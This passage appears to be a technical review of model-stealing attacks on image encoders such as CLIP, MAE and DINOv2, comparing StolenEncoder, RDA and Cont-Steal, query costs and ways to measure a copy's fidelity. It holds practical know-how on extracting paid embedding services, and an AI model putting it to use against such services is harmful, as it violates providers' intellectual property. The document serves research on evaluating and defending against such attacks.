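Going from S(x) to V(x) by way of the two embeddings of that queried input takes three steps, each shorter than ε, so S(x) and V(x) are less than 3ε apart. Suppose the victim chooses label a and the surrogate chooses label b. The victim prefers a, so only the difference between the two embeddings can favour b, and therefore

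S(x)·T_b − S(x)·T_a < 3ε‖T_b − T_a‖ ≤ 6ε

The left side is the surrogate's score for its own predicted label minus its score for the victim's. The two encoders are certain to predict the same label if the victim's score for its label a exceeds its score for every other label k by at least 3ε‖T_a − T_k‖.

That is a strict condition. Suppose the text embeddings of "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are 0.63 apart, and the victim scores a picture 0.27 for cat and 0.24 for dog. Agreement is guaranteed only if the surrogate's embedding lies within 0.047 of the victim's, a cosine similarity of about 0.999. The bound also becomes useless once ε reaches 1/3, because the left side cannot exceed ‖T_b − T_a‖. To keep ε below 1/3, every new picture would need a similarity above 0.94 to some queried picture.

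Typical errors do less damage than the worst case. If the surrogate's error points in a random direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions, only about 1/32 of its length falls along the line between "cat" and "dog". An error of length 0.5 would then change the 0.03 margin by about 0.01. Whether the surrogate can still do zero-shot classification therefore depends on how random its errors are, which can only be determined by experiment.

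The existing experiments are on graphs. The victim was GraphCLIP, which matches graphs to text descriptions and has 128 million parameters. Its owners trained only the graph encoder and used a public text encoder unchanged, so the copier already had the right text encoder. The researchers used plain regression to train three surrogates with between 1 and 11 million parameters, and tested zero-shot classification on seven new datasets. Agreement with the victim ranged from 68% to 94%. Average accuracy was 62.4% for the victim and 58.1%, 61.8% and 62.0% for the surrogates. The least accurate surrogate, a smaller version of the victim's architecture, had the highest average agreement, at 86%.

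Zero-shot ability carried over, but agreement was well below the near-perfect level predicted in the paper's theoretical discussion. The results also show why the queries have to cover the new inputs. One surrogate trained only on social-media graphs matched the victim's outputs in 93% of cases on a social-media dataset, but only 37% on a network of academic papers.

The paper argues that the same attack would work on models that link images and text, but does not test this. None of the three groups that copied CLIP tested it either. They all trained new classifiers on the surrogate's embeddings, and such classifiers can correct errors that would spoil zero-shot use. Suppose the surrogate adds the same error to every embedding, which raises every picture's score for "dog" by 0.03. A picture of a cat that scored 0.27 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog" would now be classified as a dog. A linear probe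 trained on the surrogate's embeddings would cancel this error by adjusting its offset for dogs.

A copier who has captioned pictures can train against such errors. The graph paper describes adding a second loss, which pulls each surrogate embedding towards the text embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This takes no further image queries, and captioned pictures are plentiful online. But some of the surrogate's zero-shot ability would then come from the captions. Someone with a public text encoder could train an image encoder on captioned pictures without a victim, so a fair test would include that encoder as a control.

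### Two copies of CLIP from stored embeddings

Liu et al. and Wu et al. each copied both CLIP and Google's ImageNet encoder. To copy CLIP, Liu et al. sent it each of the 113,000 STL10 pictures once and trained a ResNet-34. Wu et al. used 60,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures and trained a smaller ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy ratios as percentages.

| Task | StolenEncoder, ImageNet encoder | StolenEncoder, CLIP | RDA, ImageNet encoder | RDA, CLIP |
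|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 101 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Clothing | 98 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| House numbers | 108 | 101 | 95 | 83 |
| Traffic signs | 102 | 93 | 94 | 81 |

CLIP was harder to copy with both StolenEncoder and RDA, even though both used more images for it. The average ratio fell from 102% to 96% with StolenEncoder and from 97% to 89% with RDA.

Wu and colleagues say their attack used only 0.015% as many images as CLIP's training set, but they do not give the number of queries. They list only two changes to their default settings for the two large encoders. They trained on one view of each picture per epoch instead of five, and for CLIP they changed the loss weights. The default of ten views per prototype therefore still applied, and the attack took 600,000 queries, more than five times as many as StolenEncoder. At Clarifai's 2022 price of $3.20 per thousand queries, that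 would have cost $1,920, compared with $362 for StolenEncoder.

RDA's lower ratios on house numbers and traffic signs do not show that it is the worse method for CLIP, because it used about half as many different pictures and a smaller surrogate. It was also tested with a linear probe, which compensates less for weak embeddings than the two-layer classifier that Liu and colleagues used. Training on a single view may also have hurt, since the same change lowered RDA's result by about three points on the small CIFAR10 victim.

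Training the StolenEncoder copy took 53.9 hours on one graphics card, probably about 1/75 of the GPU time used to train the CLIP encoder it copied. The victim was a modified ResNet-50 that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which matches CLIP's ResNet-50 version. Liu and colleagues compare the copy's training time with 255,744 GPU hours, almost 5,000 times as long, but that is OpenAI's figure for its biggest ResNet version of CLIP, which uses roughly 64 times as much computation as the ResNet-50 version. Dividing by 64 gives about 4,000 hours for the smaller version. The RDA copy took 16.2 hours to train on a different card.

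### Whether the tasks tested CLIP's abilities

The four tasks measure little of what makes CLIP valuable. Liu and colleagues tested their small victims on the same tasks, so the accuracies can be compared.

| Task | SimCLR on CIFAR10 | SimCLR on STL10 | CLIP | StolenEncoder copy of CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.90% | 97.63% | 98.66% | 96.56% |
| Clothing | 89.44% | 89.98% | 90.37% | 84.75% |
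| House numbers | 59.63% | 56.97% | 70.87% | 71.27% |
| Traffic signs | 80.67% | 74.97% | 80.46% | 74.50% |

On traffic signs, an encoder trained on 50,000 small images did as well as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. CLIP's results differed clearly from those of the small encoders only on house numbers.

The STL10 column is also a rough control. That encoder learned from 105,000 STL10 pictures without any victim, and the copier of CLIP used the same collection. The STL10 encoder beat the copy of CLIP on three of the four tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the STL10 encoder is a ResNet-18 that worked with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Still, a copier who cared only about digits, clothing and traffic signs could apparently have trained an encoder on STL10 without querying CLIP.

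The copy's good result on house numbers is not strong evidence either, because StolenEncoder's copy of the much weaker CIFAR10 encoder did even better on that task. A surrogate could have an accuracy ratio of 93% to 101% on these tasks and still have learned very little of CLIP's ability to recognize thousands of kinds of object.

### Why RDA used less contrast on CLIP

RDA's loss normally weights its aligning and contrastive parts equally, but for CLIP, Wu and colleagues gave the aligning part 20 times the weight of the contrastive part. They made this change after plotting the embeddings of 2,000 CIFAR10 test pictures and finding that the ImageNet encoder's were spread more evenly than CLIP's. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training, which puts images and captions in the same space and pushes images away from captions that don't match, rather than from each other. A strong contrastive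 part would spread the surrogate's embeddings more evenly than the victim's.

The geometry supports this reasoning. The contrastive part pushes each embedding away from a weighted average of the other embeddings. If those point in all directions, their average is close to zero and the pushes largely cancel. But if unrelated pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average of many embeddings has a length of about 0.71, so the pushes add up and training would drive the surrogate away from a direction that all the victim's embeddings share.

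The plot is weaker evidence because it uses t-SNE, which does not reliably preserve how evenly points are spread. A copier can check the spread more directly by computing the average cosine similarity between random pairs of stored embeddings, which takes no extra queries. Wu and colleagues don't report a run on CLIP with equal weights, so the benefit of the change is unknown.

Losing a shared direction may do little harm to a linear probe, which can adjust for the shift. It could do much more harm in zero-shot use, where the text embeddings don't shift with the image embeddings. A copier who wants to use CLIP's text encoder therefore has a stronger reason to limit the contrastive part than one who plans to train new classifiers.

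### Cont-Steal on CLIP, a vision transformer and MAE

Sha and colleagues copied three downloaded encoders: CLIP, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) and MAE. The downstream task was CIFAR10, on which the victims were almost equally accurate (90.3% for CLIP, 89.6% for the ViT and 90.0% for MAE). Each cell of the table gives the agreement for Cont-Steal, then for plain regression.

| Source of the queries | ViT | CLIP | MAE |
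|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 96.7% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 81.5% | 71.2% / 55.5% |
| STL10 | 94.2% / 55.3% | 90.5% / 55.0% | 62.4% / 45.1% |
| House numbers | 94.4% / 58.7% | 89.3% / 57.8% | 54.8% / 41.9% |
| Clothing | 69.6% / 60.2% | 59.8% / 46.5% | 50.1% / 39.5% |

Some of these figures are high enough to show that the surrogate copied the victim's mistakes. A perfect classifier would agree with the ViT's on only 89.6% of the pictures, because it would differ on every picture the ViT got wrong. With 96.7% agreement, the surrogate must have given the same wrong answer as the ViT on at least 7.1% of the pictures, or about two thirds of the ViT's errors. For CLIP, the 90.5% agreement is only just above the victim's accuracy, so the minimum number of shared mistakes is very small. The surrogate probably shared many more, since it is unlikely to have been right on every picture that CLIP got right.

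The surrogates may have started from pretrained weights, though Sha and colleagues give no separate details of the surrogates for these three victims. Pretraining would explain why house numbers worked so much better as queries on CLIP than on the small BYOL victim, because the surrogate would already have had features suited to images of frogs and trucks.

Each copy took five million queries if it was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training pictures for 100 epochs, with a new view of each picture in every epoch. Those queries would cost $300 at the 2026 price of six cents per thousand, but $16,000 at Clarifai's 2022 price.

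### Why MAE copied less well

MAE had the lowest agreement with every source of queries and both losses. Accuracy cannot explain this, since the three victims were about equally accurate. The transformer architecture cannot explain it either, because the ViT was the easiest of the three to copy with Cont-Steal.

MAE's weaker invariance is a more likely cause. Under Cont-Steal, the two encoders receive different views, so if the victim's embedding changes with colour or position, the surrogate has to predict the embedding of a view it was not given. At best, it can predict something like an average over the possible views. With STL10 pictures, Cont-Steal's agreement was 36 points higher than regression's for CLIP but only 17 points higher for MAE, and the pattern was similar with house numbers.

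With CIFAR10 images, however, Cont-Steal helped MAE more than CLIP. The regression baseline, which uses no altered views, also did badly on MAE, reaching 55.5% compared with 81.5% for CLIP, so something other than altered views must contribute.

Categories may account for only a small part of the variation in MAE's embeddings, and colours, textures and positions for most of it. Suppose one entry of an embedding records the background colour and varies evenly between −10 and 10, while another is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A surrogate that reproduces the colour perfectly and always returns 0 for the animal captures 97% of the variation, but no classifier can use its embeddings to tell cats from dogs. A linear probe on the victim still can, by giving the second entry a large weight. This would explain how MAE can support an accurate classifier and still be hard to copy.

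If this is right, a copier could improve the result by normalising the stored embeddings before training, as some distillation systems do. However, this also magnifies any noise in the entries that vary least. Sha and colleagues didn't try normalising, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report copying a masked-image encoder.

MAE is also an extreme case. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders combine masking with an objective that matches different views, so their embeddings should be more stable than MAE's under the usual alterations.

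### Distillation of recent encoders

The victims so far are old and mostly small. In the supplement to *Refine, Discriminate and Align (RDA)*, Wu and colleagues also copied two encoders downloaded from OpenMMLab and Hugging Face, using their standard 2,500 pictures. The accuracy ratios were 85% and 99.5% on CIFAR10, and 108% and 91% on CIFAR100. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. A ratio of 108% on a task with a hundred classes, from so few pictures, suggests that the victim did poorly.

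No published attack appears to have copied DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, a recent Google model that links images and text. But the weights of all three are public, and engineers have distilled student networks from them. These students show how much of a large encoder's ability another network can learn from its outputs.

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) tests whether public images are enough for this, using a method called Proteus. Meta trained the largest DINOv2 model on a private collection of 142 million images, then used the same collection to distil it into smaller ones. Proteus instead distils DINOv2 on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, less than 1% as many. The students performed about as well as Meta's small models across 19 benchmarks in classification, segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel) and depth estimation. In one comparison, the Proteus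 student had a smaller teacher than Meta's student of the same size.

Meta included ImageNet pictures in DINOv2's private training collection, so ImageNet is not a neutral choice for copying that model. But Proteus also worked on two teachers trained on other data, CLIP (400 million captioned images) and SynCLR (600 million undisclosed synthetic images). This is evidence that a copier can use a modest public dataset to extract much of what an encoder learned from a private one.

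A comparison with an older method, DeiT, suggests that the ability came from the teacher and not just from the pictures. DeiT also distils on ImageNet, but its teacher is a classifier trained on labels. A very small Proteus student did better than the DeiT model on every measure. Proteus also achieved respectable results when all the training views came from one image. A distiller can run the teacher on as many views as needed, so this result is consistent with the finding that a copier with a fixed budget should spend it on different pictures.

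RADIO models learn from several teachers at once. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes a version with three teachers: SigLIP 2, the segmentation model SAM 3, and the largest DINOv3 model, which has seven billion parameters. The table compares a much smaller student with DINOv3 on ADE20k, a set of images of everyday scenes. A linear probe labels the regions of each image, and the score, out of 100, measures how well they overlap with the correct ones.

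| Picture width | DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | C-RADIOv4-H |
|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| 1,024 pixels | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| 1,536 pixels | 57.8 | 57.7 |

The student scored within a point of its teacher DINOv3 at every size. It also had two other teachers, so some of its ability may have come from them. SigLIP 2 is an unlikely source, though, because in another comparison in the same report, a SigLIP 2 model scored only 44.0 on segmentation, against 54.8 for a mid-sized DINOv3.

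The report also states that the student inherited SigLIP 2's alignment with text. This is the closest evidence from images on zero-shot copying, and it shows that a student can learn an image encoder's outputs well enough to remain useful with text, at least when the engineers have full access to the teacher. *SigLino* (2025) and *GRAFT* (2026) continue work on this kind of model. *SigLino* aims to make distillation from several teachers more efficient, and *GRAFT* adds teachers over time.

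### What a copier would lack

An engineer who distils a public encoder has access to far more of it than a customer of an embedding service does. The biggest difference is the patch vectors, which segmentation depends on. A transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches produces 1,024 of them for a 512-by-512-pixel picture, while a service usually returns one vector for the whole picture. The copier could send each patch as a separate picture, but this would take 1,024 queries, and the encoder would process each patch without its surroundings. The scores on ADE20k are therefore weak evidence of what a copier could achieve.

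The engineer can also train the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers, which show how the teacher computes its output. A copier has only the final output, so the SimReg experiments by Navaneet and colleagues, which used only final embeddings, are a more realistic guide than the RADIO models. Their ResNet-18 student had an accuracy ratio of 92% on ImageNet, although the gap may be due to the student's smaller size rather than the lack of access to the teacher's intermediate layers.

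An engineer needs only computing time to run the teacher on a new view, but a copier pays for each query. At six cents per thousand queries, sending the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures once would cost about $77, and sending a new view of each picture in each of 100 epochs would cost about $7,700. Reusing stored embeddings would save most of that money, but in the ImageNet experiments of Beyer and colleagues, fixed targets limited how well students did in long training runs.

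A service may also shorten, rescale or round the embedding, and it may resize the picture in a way the copier does not know. The engineer controls all of this. Researchers could measure the effect of these restrictions without attacking anyone by repeating the Proteus experiments with only one vector and one stored reply per picture.

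## How closely the copies match

StolenEncoder and RDA both achieved accuracy ratios close to 100% on most tasks when copying small victims trained with SimCLR. The table gives these ratios as percentages, with each victim named after its training images.

| Task | StolenEncoder, STL10 | StolenEncoder, food | StolenEncoder, CIFAR10 | RDA, STL10 | RDA, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
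| Clothing | 100 | 101 | 101 | 98 | 101 |
| House numbers | 129 | 125 | 129 | 114 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 102 |

The twelve StolenEncoder ratios range from 98% to 129%, and the eight RDA ratios from 90% to 114%. Wu and colleagues say they stole "nearly 100% of the functionality" of both victims. The copies were about as useful as the originals on these four tasks, but the ratios do not show that the copies behave like their victims, and some show that they behave differently.

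### Why a ratio near 100% does not establish fidelity

Encoders differ little in accuracy on handwritten digits. The three victims that Liu and colleagues trained scored between 97.6% and 97.9%, and the copies between 97.7% and 98.0%. A classifier with two hidden layers, like the one they used, gets about 98% of these digits right from the raw pixels, so an encoder that preserved only the pen strokes could have a ratio of 100%.

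The surrogate of the CIFAR10 victim is not a close copy, because its classifier's accuracy on house numbers was 129% of the victim's. The victim's classifier was right on 59.6% of the test images and the surrogate's on 77.0%. On at least 17.4% of all test images, then, the surrogate's classifier was right and the victim's was wrong, so the two agreed on at most 82.6%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that surrogates sometimes outperform the victim because the victim fits its training images more closely and does worse on unfamiliar ones. If so, a ratio above 100% reflects a weakness in the victim that the surrogate didn't copy. Their tests, which always used a ResNet-18 surrogate but varied the architecture of the CIFAR10 victim, show how misleading such ratios can be.

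| Victim | House numbers: victim | House numbers: copy | Ratio | Traffic signs: victim | Traffic signs: copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.8% | 73.7% | 100% | 61.8% | 62.8% | 102% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.7% | 70.1% | 114% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 87% |
| DenseNet121 | 49.5% | 67.2% | 136% | 54.7% | 52.1% | 95% |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.5% | 58.5% | 213% | 33.9% | 24.0% | 71% |
| VGG19 | 26.3% | 41.3% | 157% | 13.3% | 11.3% | 85% |

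The copy of the MobileNetV2, one of the weakest victims, has the highest ratio in the table, on house numbers. The MobileNetV2 scores 46 points lower than the ResNet-18 on this task, but its copy scores only 15 points lower than the ResNet-18's copy, so the ratio more than doubles even though the copy is worse. The copy of the MobileNetV2 also has the lowest ratio in the table, 71% on traffic signs. Its two ratios average 142%, which is far from both.

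The victim's measured accuracy also varies between research groups. Encoders trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10 gave 49.2% accuracy on house numbers for Sha and colleagues, 59.6% for Liu and colleagues, 65.1% for Dziedzic and colleagues and 73.8% for Wu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' copy reached 77.0%, which is 129% of their own victim's accuracy but 104% of the highest victim accuracy.

Part of the variation comes from the classifier placed on top of the encoder. For the 43 traffic signs, Liu and colleagues' classifier has about 404,000 weights, compared with 22,000 for a linear probe, so it can compensate more for a poor copy. Other details of the training must matter too, because with the larger classifier the CIFAR10 victim scored 19 points higher on traffic signs but 14 points lower on house numbers.

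The pictures were also tiny. For the small victims, both groups used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224. To test their copies of CLIP and Google's ImageNet encoder, Liu and colleagues enlarged the downstream pictures to 224 by 224. But the digit and clothing pictures were originally only 28 by 28, and enlarging them added no detail. A victim's ability to recognise fine detail therefore made little difference in any of these tests.

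### Where gaps open

The same RDA copy that reached 99% to 102% of the victim's accuracy on the four easy tasks reached 83% of it on CIFAR100 and 86% on CIFAR10. The copy classified 44.3% of the CIFAR100 pictures correctly, which implies that the victim classified about 53.3% correctly.

The copy did relatively badly on CIFAR10, the dataset the victim was trained on. This would be expected if much of the copy's ability on easy tasks came from its own architecture and training pictures. The copy can learn to detect strokes and edges from almost any pictures, but it has to learn about animals and vehicles from the victim's embeddings or from its own pictures. On bird species, which differ in small details, the ratio was 57%. Dziedzic and colleagues' copy of an ImageNet encoder shows a similar pattern, with almost no gap on clothing and a large gap on CIFAR100.

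### Accuracy and agreement

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate can agree on as few as 60% of the test images, if they never misclassify the same image, or as many as 100%, if they make identical mistakes. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over nine wrong classes, they agree on about 64%.

Sha and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement were strongly correlated in their experiments, with accuracy about 0.94 times agreement. They conclude that agreement can be used alongside accuracy to measure success. This does not mean that accuracy can replace agreement.

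Some correlation between a copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original is inevitable, because two classifiers agree whenever both are right. In the paper's watermarking tests, a clean CIFAR10 encoder gave 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR10. If copies of it made mistakes independently of the original, those with accuracies of 20%, 50% and 80% would still agree with it on 19%, 44% and 70% of the images. These points lie almost on a straight line.

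The slope is more informative than the correlation. At 50% accuracy, Sha and colleagues' line gives 53% agreement, 9 points more than expected if the copies and victims made mistakes independently. So the copies probably shared some of the victims' mistakes, though unrelated classifiers also tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. The line cannot hold for very faithful copies of this victim, because it predicts 94% accuracy at full agreement, but a perfect copy would have the victim's accuracy of 87%.

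If a copy's accuracy is higher than its agreement with the victim, it repeated fewer than half of the victim's mistakes. Each measure counts the images that both classifiers got right. Accuracy also counts the images that only the copy got right, while agreement also counts those on which both gave the same wrong answer. Higher accuracy therefore means that the copy corrected more of the victim's mistakes than it repeated.

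The best copy of the SimCLR victim in Sha and colleagues' comparison of methods had an accuracy of 85.4% and agreed with the victim on 84.5% of pictures. Because it gave the correct answer slightly more often than the victim's answer, it must have repeated fewer than half of the victim's mistakes. The agreement mostly reflects two good classifiers being right about the same pictures, so it overstates how closely the copy matches the victim. The copy of the much larger vision transformer was more faithful, with agreement well above the victim's own accuracy.

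Full agreement may not be a realistic target. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes an experiment on classifiers in which the copier had the victim's training data and all its training settings. The highest agreement was 93.4%, because training involves randomness. The figure depends on the task, but a second network trained the same way as the victim is a useful baseline for judging any copy.

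Agreement also ignores confidence, so a victim that assigns "cat" a 51% probability and a copy that assigns it 99% count as a perfect match. Jagielski and colleagues point out that matching confidence helps with membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a particular picture was in the victim's training data.

### The transfer test

Sha and colleagues also tested whether a copy can help someone attack the original with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. The original was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, with a linear layer trained to classify STL10 pictures. They copied the encoder with Cont-Steal, using STL10 pictures as queries.

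They made the images with three standard methods that use the surrogate's gradients to find pixel changes that raise its loss. FGSM takes a single step, BIM takes several smaller ones, and PGD usually does the same as BIM but from a random starting point. They then gave the images to the victim. As a control, they made similar images using a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers. The table shows accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

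| Method | Surrogate, on its own images | Victim, on the surrogate's images | Victim, on the control's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.7% | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 5.4% | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| PGD | 9.2% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

Images made on the surrogate lowered accuracy more than images made on the house-number model with all three methods, by 4 to 6 points. But most of the drop did not depend on copying the victim. The victim, which appears to be the same one, was 73.4% accurate on unaltered images. With PGD, images from the surrogate lowered its accuracy by 53.1 points and images from the house-number model lowered it by 48.8 points, or 92% as much.

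A model trained only on digits did so much harm to a classifier of animals and vehicles that the changes were probably large enough to disrupt almost any network. Random changes of the same size would be a useful second control.

The remaining advantage of 4 to 6 points may not come from the victim either. The surrogate had trained on STL10 photographs, the kind of picture under attack, and the control had not. A fairer control would be an encoder that the copier trained on the same STL10 photographs without querying the victim. If attack images made with it transferred as well as the surrogate's, the advantage would be due to the training photographs.

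BIM left the surrogate's accuracy at 5.4% and the victim's at 19.2%, whereas a perfect copy would have failed on the same images as its victim. The test is modest evidence that a copy can help with further attacks, and somewhat stronger evidence that this copy responded to small changes differently from the original.

### Comparing embeddings directly

In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) argue that no single downstream task can show how similar two encoders are, because the task reduces each embedding to one label and its result depends on the classifier's data and training. They therefore compare the embeddings directly. For 20,000 of the victim's training pictures, they subtract each encoder's average embedding, scale the results to length 1, and average the cosine similarity between the victim's and the copy's embeddings of the same picture.

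The next table lists this score alongside accuracy ratios from the earlier paper by Dziedzic and colleagues. Both papers used the same kind of ImageNet victim, ImageNet pictures as queries and the InfoNCE loss, but the copies may differ.

| Queries | Cosine similarity | Ratio on clothing | Ratio on CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 96% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.52 | 97% | 54% |
| 200,000 | 0.76 | 98% | 75% |
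| 250,000 | 0.78 | 98% | 80% |

The similarity doubled between the smallest and largest budgets, while the ratio on clothing rose by only two points. On clothing alone, the smallest-budget copy would have seemed nearly perfect, although its cosine similarity of 0.38 means that its embeddings typically pointed almost 70° away from the victim's. The ratio on CIFAR100 followed the similarity much more closely. Even the best copy's embeddings were about 39° away from the victim's, too far for the two models to be interchangeable.

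Small victim encoders were easier to match. Copies of a CIFAR10 encoder reached a similarity of 0.95 with CIFAR10 pictures as queries, but only 0.50 with pictures of house numbers. Encoders trained independently of the victim scored below 0.01.

These results also help explain why, in the earlier paper, an InfoNCE copy of a CIFAR10 encoder was further from its victim in Euclidean distance than an unrelated encoder was. If the copy's directions matched as well as a similarity of 0.95 suggests, most of that distance must have come from the embeddings' lengths or a constant offset, both of which the cosine score removes. A report on fidelity should therefore give errors in direction and length separately.

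A copy can match the victim's embeddings more closely and still be less useful. With 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures as queries to the ImageNet victim, the average distance from the victim's embeddings was 25.2 for a copy trained with squared error and 36.2 for one trained with InfoNCE. But a linear probe on the squared-error copy classified only 27.3% of STL10 pictures correctly, compared with 56.8% for the InfoNCE copy. The errors that matter for telling categories apart can be a small part of the total distance.

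The cosine score also depends on the order of the entries in each embedding. When Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues shuffled the entries of a copy's embeddings, the score dropped to almost zero, although a new linear probe would have worked equally well. They propose a second score, based on an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much information the two sets of embeddings share. Shuffling hardly changed this score, but it separated copies from independent encoders poorly. For a victim trained on images of house numbers, copies scored 0.94 to 0.96 and independent encoders scored 0.90.

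Another option is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities among pictures in one encoder with the pattern in the other. Put the embeddings of the same pictures into two matrices, P for the victim and Q for the surrogate, with one row per picture and each column's average subtracted. The simplest version is

CKA = ‖PᵀQ‖² / (‖PᵀP‖ · ‖QᵀQ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the surrogate's embeddings are a rotated, shuffled or uniformly rescaled version of the victim's, and the two encoders can have different output sizes. A high CKA with a low cosine similarity would indicate that the surrogate had learned the victim's geometry but not its coordinates.

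### What a stronger test would include

A stronger test would use full-size photographs and include both categories distinguished by fine detail, such as bird species, and images from the victim's own subject area. It would train a linear probe and a larger classifier on each encoder, tune the settings separately, and report accuracies as well as ratios.

A fuller comparison of the surrogate and the victim would include a dense task such as segmentation, which requires an answer for every part of a picture. A researcher who copies a public encoder can extract the patch vectors needed for this from both networks after training, even if the surrogate was trained without the victim's patch vectors. This would show whether a surrogate trained only on whole-picture embeddings had also learned where things are in a picture.

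Retrieval tests the embeddings without any new classifier. For each of a thousand query images, the researcher uses the victim to find the ten nearest images in a large collection, then does the same with the surrogate. The score is the number of images the two lists share. A second run uses the surrogate's embeddings to search an index built with the victim's. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes similar work on text, which measures the similarity of embedding models by CKA or by the documents they retrieve.

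The test also needs a control encoder that never saw the victim's outputs. The researcher can then calculate how much of the gap between control and victim the copy closed:

(copy − control) / (victim − control)

With 2,500 pictures, StolenEncoder's copy scored 79.17% on traffic signs. That is 98% of the victim's accuracy, but the copy closed only 84% of the gap between local pretraining (71.40%) and the victim (80.67%). If local pretraining does as well as the victim on a task, that gap is close to zero and the task cannot measure copying.

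An untrained encoder is also worth including in the comparison. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) found that an encoder with random weights separated a graph's nodes by class into clusters that closely resembled a trained encoder's. Graphs are a special case because a node's connections already carry much of the information, but an untrained encoder could also do well on easy image tasks.

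*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries instead of reporting only the final figure. It also describes tests on inputs from outside the usual test distribution, since a copy can match the original on ordinary inputs but differ on others. For image encoders, drawings, medical scans and photographs of text would be suitable, while random pixels would be of little interest.

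No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine these elements for a copied image encoder. *BESA* (2025), an attack on services that alter their embeddings as a defence, still evaluates its surrogates by downstream classification accuracy. The closest recent work, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026), concerns classifiers and examines how much a copy's behaviour can vary when its agreement with the victim stays high.

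The researchers copied each victim model with two attacks, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly disabling between 1% and 10% of its units. On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim in about 96% of cases, and no variant differed from the unaltered copy on more than 4.35% of the X-rays. But with 1% of the units disabled, there were about 30% of X-rays on which at least one variant gave a different answer, and with 10% disabled, the share was over 70%.

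The larger percentages make the disagreement look worse than it is, and they are hard to interpret because they grow with the number of variants. With 5,000 variants at each setting, even rare, random changes in the answers will affect most cases. The variants are also perturbed versions of one copy, not separate copies. Still, the experiment shows that high average agreement does not determine the answers on many individual cases. For encoders, a more informative experiment would train several surrogates from different random starts on the same stored embeddings, which takes no extra queries, and check whether they agree with one another where they disagree with the victim.
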